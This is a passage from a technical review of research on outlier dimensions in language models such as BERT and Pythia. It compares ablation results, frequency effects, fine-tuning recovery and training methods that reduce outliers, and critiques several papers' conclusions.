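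The intact model provides more direct evidence, because the values at BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 correlate with the frequency of the input token. At 381, the correlation is weak in the first and last layers and strongest in layers 4–6, where removing the dimension also does the most harm. At 308, by contrast, the correlation is strong in the early layers and fades towards the output, while the harm to masked-word prediction grows. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 behaves like 381, and dimension 77 behaves like 308. Tracking frequency may therefore explain why 381 and 588 matter, but it does not explain 308 and 77 well.

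### Attention to special tokens

BERT's input includes a marker at the start and a separator after each piece of text. In many attention heads, most tokens attend heavily to these markers or to punctuation. This pattern appears as vertical bars in a plot with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token. Puccetti and colleagues plotted the 12 heads of BERT's layer 10 for one example from MNLI, and the bars vanished when they zeroed the outliers. The diagonal lines in the plots then looked stronger, but only because each token's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight removed from the bars moved elsewhere.

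One example could be unrepresentative, so the group also ran 1,500 WikiText sequences through the intact model and correlated the average attention each token received with its value at the outlier index. The correlation was about zero for random dimensions and clearly higher for the outlier, although the outlier's correlation turned negative in some of the first and last layers. Excluding special tokens didn't change the overall trend but made it less stable across heads.

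The arithmetic of attention suggests why the two are related. Let $h_t$ be the outlier's value at token $t$, $b$ the column of the key matrix that reads it, and $\tilde k_t$ the rest of the key. The score that token $s$ gives to token $t$, with query $q_s$, is then proportional to

$$q_s\cdot\tilde k_t+h_t\,(q_s\cdot b).$$

If $q_s\cdot b$ is positive and similar for every attending token, the second term raises whole columns of the plot, especially those where $h_t$ is large. Zeroing the dimension removes that term. This would explain both the bars and the correlation, but the group didn't measure whether $q_s\cdot b$ meets this condition.

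Puccetti and colleagues hypothesize that BERT does badly on language tasks without its outliers because it can no longer focus on the special markers. One could test this by running the ablated model with the intact model's attention weights and measuring how much accuracy returns. It is also unclear why losing attention to a separator should hurt so much. Qiu and colleagues offer one possible answer for next-token models, citing earlier findings that tokens that attract this attention have small value vectors. Attending to them adds almost nothing to the hidden state, so a head can use them to keep its output small. Without them, the head would add more information from other tokens.

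### Three BERTs trained on altered text

A correlation with frequency can't show that frequency causes the outliers, so Puccetti's group trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights, for 327,500 steps each. The first model read ordinary text with a separator after every sentence. The second read text with one separator per 256-token sequence, which cut the number of separators roughly tenfold. For the third, the group kept the sentence separators but replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones, to make the frequency distribution less skewed. It then fine-tuned each model on MNLI and zeroed the outliers one at a time. The accuracies were:

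| Dimension zeroed | Separator after every sentence | Separator every 256 tokens | Common tokens partly replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| 378 | 66.9 | 47.4 | – |
| 281 | 78.8 | – | – |
| 353 | – | – | 75.8 |
| 362 | – | – | 74.4 |

The third model developed two outliers, but zeroing either one lowers performance by at most 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 for dimension 378 in the other two models. A less skewed distribution seems to have made the outliers much less important.

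Puccetti and colleagues point out that the third model is also weaker when intact, which may be why it depends less on its outliers. This is plausible, since removing outliers from early BERT checkpoints was harmless. But a gap of only about 3 points seems too small to explain why zeroing the third model's worst outlier does less than a fifth of the damage. Zeroing dimension 378 in a checkpoint of the first model, saved when its accuracy reached 76.8%, would settle whether the weaker performance is the cause.

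Another confound is that random rare words break the grammar of the sentences, so the third model learned from noisier text. A fairer control would replace the same number of common tokens with equally common ones, which would add the noise but preserve the frequencies.

The result for separators is harder to interpret. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the separator's high frequency is part of the cause, yet the model trained on far fewer separators depends much more on dimension 378. They suggest that a model with only one damaging outlier relies on it more. That is possible, but each condition had only one training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

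The group also looked for outliers in a protein sequence model and an audio model, and found none. It attributes this to their small vocabularies of 30 to 40 tokens, which leave less room for skewed token frequencies. However, its Vision Transformer has outliers even though it reads image patches and has no vocabulary. Skewed word frequencies may strengthen the effect in language models, but they can't be the only cause of outliers.

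### Frequent words in next-token models

Macocco and colleagues found the opposite in five of their eight next-token models. With their last-layer outliers zeroed, these five models predicted a wider range of tokens, chose common ones less often, and were less accurate. The table shows how many distinct tokens each model predicted for the 50,000 text fragments. It also gives the slope of a line relating the logarithm of a token's frequency in the model's predictions to the logarithm of its frequency in WikiText. A slope above 1 means the model favours common tokens too strongly.

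| Model | Distinct tokens, intact | Distinct tokens, zeroed | Slope, intact | Slope, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 7,504 | 11,116 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8,317 | 13,320 | 1.24 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,034 | 12,030 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8,171 | 11,233 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 6,334 | 7,098 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| OPT-13B | 7,911 | 9,026 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8,229 | 8,539 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
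| Stable LM 2 12B | 8,029 | 1,821 | 1.27 | 1.72 |

Macocco and colleagues attribute the change to what the outliers add directly to each token's score. Their clearest example compares the words "the" and "States" in Pythia. The outliers add about 5 to the score of "the" when the model predicts "the". In a context like "the United", where the right word is "States", they still add about 5 to "the" and only a little to "States". Pythia predicts "States" because the other dimensions raise its score by enough to overcome the outliers' larger contribution to "the".

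Suppose the outliers add 5 to the score for "the" and 1 to the score for "States". Pythia then chooses "States" only if the other dimensions add over 4 more to its score than to the score for "the". With the outliers zeroed, any advantage is enough. Pythia predicts "States" equally often either way, which is why Macocco and colleagues picked it as an example. The other dimensions must therefore usually give it a wide margin. When the margin is narrow, zeroing the outliers makes Pythia choose the rarer word instead.

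A preference like this is useful because most text consists of a few very common words. "The" and "a" alone make up 7.5% of the correct answers in the group's data. By Bayes' rule, the log probability of a word in a context is

$$\log p(v\mid x)=\log p(v)+\log p(x\mid v)-\log p(x),$$

and the outliers seem to supply something close to the first term, which doesn't depend on the context. In the example, a preference of 4 for "the" over "States" would be right if "the" were about 55 times as common ($e^4\approx55$).

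The outliers' contribution can't be strictly constant, although Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term. If it were, a model that kept only its outliers would make the same prediction every time. OPT nearly does this, predicting "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments, but Pythia predicts "the" for 15,272 fragments and 194 other tokens for the rest. The values of some Pythia outliers also correlate with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. The outliers therefore carry some information about the context, although this may matter little once the other dimensions are present. Replacing each outlier with its average, and leaving everything else intact, would show how much that information matters.

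### Why BERT and Pythia change in opposite directions

Macocco and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Puccetti's because BERT isn't a next-token model, or because the two groups select outliers differently. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither accounts for the result in Stable LM. It is a next-token model, and its outliers meet the same criterion as Pythia's, yet zeroing them makes it predict common tokens more often, as in BERT.

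Where the groups zeroed the dimensions seems more important. Macocco's group zeroed them after the last layer, when the network had already processed the context. This removed a preference for common words without otherwise changing the scores, so rarer words became more likely. Puccetti's group zeroed BERT's outliers in every layer, which disrupts the computation that extracts information from the context. With less of that information, a model should predict common words more often. BERT can still give common words higher scores without its outliers because its prediction head has a learned bias for each vocabulary entry, whereas Pythia's output layer has no such bias.

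If this is right, the two results are compatible, and swapping the procedures should reverse them. Zeroing Pythia's outliers in every layer should damage its use of context and push it towards common words. Zeroing BERT's outliers only after layer 12 should push it towards common words much less. Neither group reports these experiments. This would still not explain the Stable LM result, since Macocco's group zeroed that model's outliers only at the output.

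"Frequency" also refers to different things in the two papers. Puccetti's correlation concerns the token BERT is processing, while Macocco's analysis concerns the token the model is about to predict. An outlier dimension could encode that the current token is common without making the model more likely to predict a common token next.

### Dependence and necessity

A dimension's role in a trained model leaves open whether the model had to use it. Let $L_\theta$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $L^{0}_\theta$ the loss of the same model with dimension $j$ held at zero. An ablation takes the trained weights $\theta^*$ and measures

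$$\text{dependence}=L^{0}_{\theta^*}-L_{\theta^*}.$$

Whether the dimension is necessary depends on the best that any weights can do without it:

$$\text{necessity}=\min_\theta L^{0}_\theta-\min_\theta L_\theta .$$

If $\theta^*$ is close to the best possible set of weights, necessity can't be much larger than dependence, but it can be far smaller. For a single coordinate, necessity must be close to zero, because a BERT with 767 dimensions would surely be about as good as one with 768. The more interesting questions are whether a trained BERT can adjust to losing its outliers, and whether a good model can work without any outliers.

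### Recovery through fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues investigated whether BERT can adjust by changing the order of the steps. They zeroed the outlier parameters in the pretrained BERT-base first and fine-tuned it on each GLUE task afterwards. The table gives the change in score relative to the intact model, with an ablation of ten random dimensions as a control:

| Task | Random dimensions | 308 | 381 | 308 and 381 |
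|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | −0.3 | +0.3 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| STS-B | −0.05 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| MNLI | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | −0.2 | +1.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| CoLA | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| SST-2 | −0.06 | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| QQP | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| QNLI | −0.3 | 0 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| RTE | +0.6 | −5.1 | +4.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

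Zeroing both outliers after fine-tuning lowers the nine scores by 21.8 points on average. Zeroing them before fine-tuning avoids about 93% of that loss, and the STS-B score drops by 1.6 points instead of 44.1.

The paper's text reports an average loss of 1.1 points, but the nine figures in its table average 1.5. For the random dimensions, the text reports an average loss of 0.31, but this is the average size of the changes regardless of sign, and the gains and losses cancel when signs are included. All nine scores fall when both outliers are missing, so the small remaining loss is probably real. Puccetti and colleagues slightly overstate the recovery when they describe it as free of negative effects.

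Fine-tuning on the small tasks is very unlikely to have restored BERT's outliers, even if the group left the zeroed parameters free to change. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so four epochs in batches of 64 come to about 160 steps. At the group's learning rate of 0.00005, the usual optimiser could move a parameter by roughly 0.008 in that time. This is far too little to restore a scaling factor near 1, so the other weights must have adjusted.

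The recovery shows that much of the damage occurred because the later weights were tuned to certain values at dimensions 308 and 381. A short period of training was enough to adapt those weights to zeros. The recovery also shows that these GLUE tasks don't require the two dimensions.

Recovery after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that everything BERT learned in pretraining survives without the outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues expected a strong recovery because even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well. A model could therefore lose some of its knowledge of language and still score well after fine-tuning.

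The experiment also doesn't show that BERT could relearn its original task, because Kovaleva and colleagues don't report how far further pretraining would bring the masked-word loss back down. To test this, one could hold both coordinates at zero, continue training on masked text and track the loss, while checking whether other dimensions became outliers instead. Gradual retraining restored almost all of GPT-2's next-word performance when LayerNorm was removed, which gives some reason to think BERT could recover too.

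### Models trained with smaller outliers

Several groups have tried to prevent outliers from forming during training. Like Dettmers and colleagues, they are mainly interested in quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. If a model without outliers reaches the same loss, that also shows that a good model doesn't need them.

Qiu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, since they report the loss for every variant. They trained next-token models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, with these results:

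| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Training fails |
| RMSNorm replaced by a function of each entry alone | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, learned scaling before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
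| Gated attention, gated RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

A gate is a small added network that uses the current input to multiply each entry of a vector by a number between 0 and 1. Gated attention applies one inside self-attention, and gated RMSNorm applies one to the output of each normaliser. A gate can shrink entries directly, without a large outlier to inflate the normaliser's denominator.

Preventing large values without providing a substitute makes the model worse. Clipping at 100 makes training fail, and removing the normaliser raises the loss by about 0.25. With gates in both places, the largest activation falls from 6,000 to 430 and the loss falls slightly. Even the model with gated attention and every value clipped at 10 ends with a lower loss than the ordinary model. The gated models differ by only a few thousandths, and Qiu and colleagues report a single loss for each, so their order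 means little. But shrinking the outliers with gates clearly doesn't raise the loss noticeably.

The group also tested gated RMSNorm in a 24.6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model's average score over eleven benchmarks was 54.8, compared with 52.7 for a version with gated attention only. The persistent outlier at index 304 became much smaller.

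Qiu and colleagues' results support the claim that the models they trained need some way to rescale the hidden state. Outliers are one way to do it, and gates work at least as well, so the results don't support their broader claim that this rescaling by outliers is "essential" to training. They acknowledge that they don't know why rescaling is necessary.

A model can have outlier dimensions without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, which has learned parameters that absorb surplus attention. Some of its dimensions still have large values at most tokens. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, also has such dimensions, though its largest activation is only 38.5.

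Other groups have changed attention or added penalties to reduce outliers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outliers to the softmax in self-attention, replaces them with an explicit scaling that depends on the context, and reports that this improved convergence. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that an earlier method that clipped the softmax did not work for next-token models, and presents a modified version that does. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) keeps the usual design but penalises high kurtosis in the activations and learns where to clip them. Its 1-billion-parameter model computes in 4 bits and remains competitive with a 16-bit baseline.

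### Changing the optimiser

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removes the features of training that treat individual coordinates differently, rather than adding a gate. The usual optimiser, Adam, adapts the step size for each weight separately, which can favour particular coordinates. Park and colleagues replace it with Muon, which computes the update for a weight matrix as a whole. They also give RMSNorm one learned scale for all dimensions instead of one per dimension, and add a learned projection that spreads out large values from the token embeddings.

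Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 1,818.56 for a standard model. Quantized to 4 bits, their model averages 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam, with a 2% training overhead. They conclude that outliers result from training methods and are not inherent to language models.

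The 4-bit comparison doesn't show that the two models are equally good at full precision, because quantisation harms the model with outliers more. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) says the method sacrifices neither efficiency nor performance, but a direct comparison of the unquantised losses would be the right evidence.

Low kurtosis also doesn't show that the model has stopped using a large, steady component, because kurtosis detects extreme values in single coordinates. A vector of length 100 is a huge outlier if it lies along one coordinate of a 2,048-dimensional hidden state, but if it is spread evenly over all the coordinates, it adds only about 2.2 to each. It increases RMSNorm's denominator by the same amount either way. Muon may therefore have removed the outlier coordinates while leaving a large direction that has the same effect. One could check by averaging the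 hidden states over many tokens, measuring how much of their squared length lies along that average, and ablating that direction as one would a single coordinate.

Together with Qiu's results, this makes it fairly clear that next-token models don't need outlier coordinates as large as those that ordinary training produces. It is less certain whether they need something that serves the same function. There is even less evidence for BERT, because all the models in Qiu's comparison, unlike BERT, normalise before each sublayer and predict the next token. The closest case is Puccetti's third BERT-medium, which has only mild outliers and scores about 3 points lower on MNLI, but its noisier training text could explain the gap.
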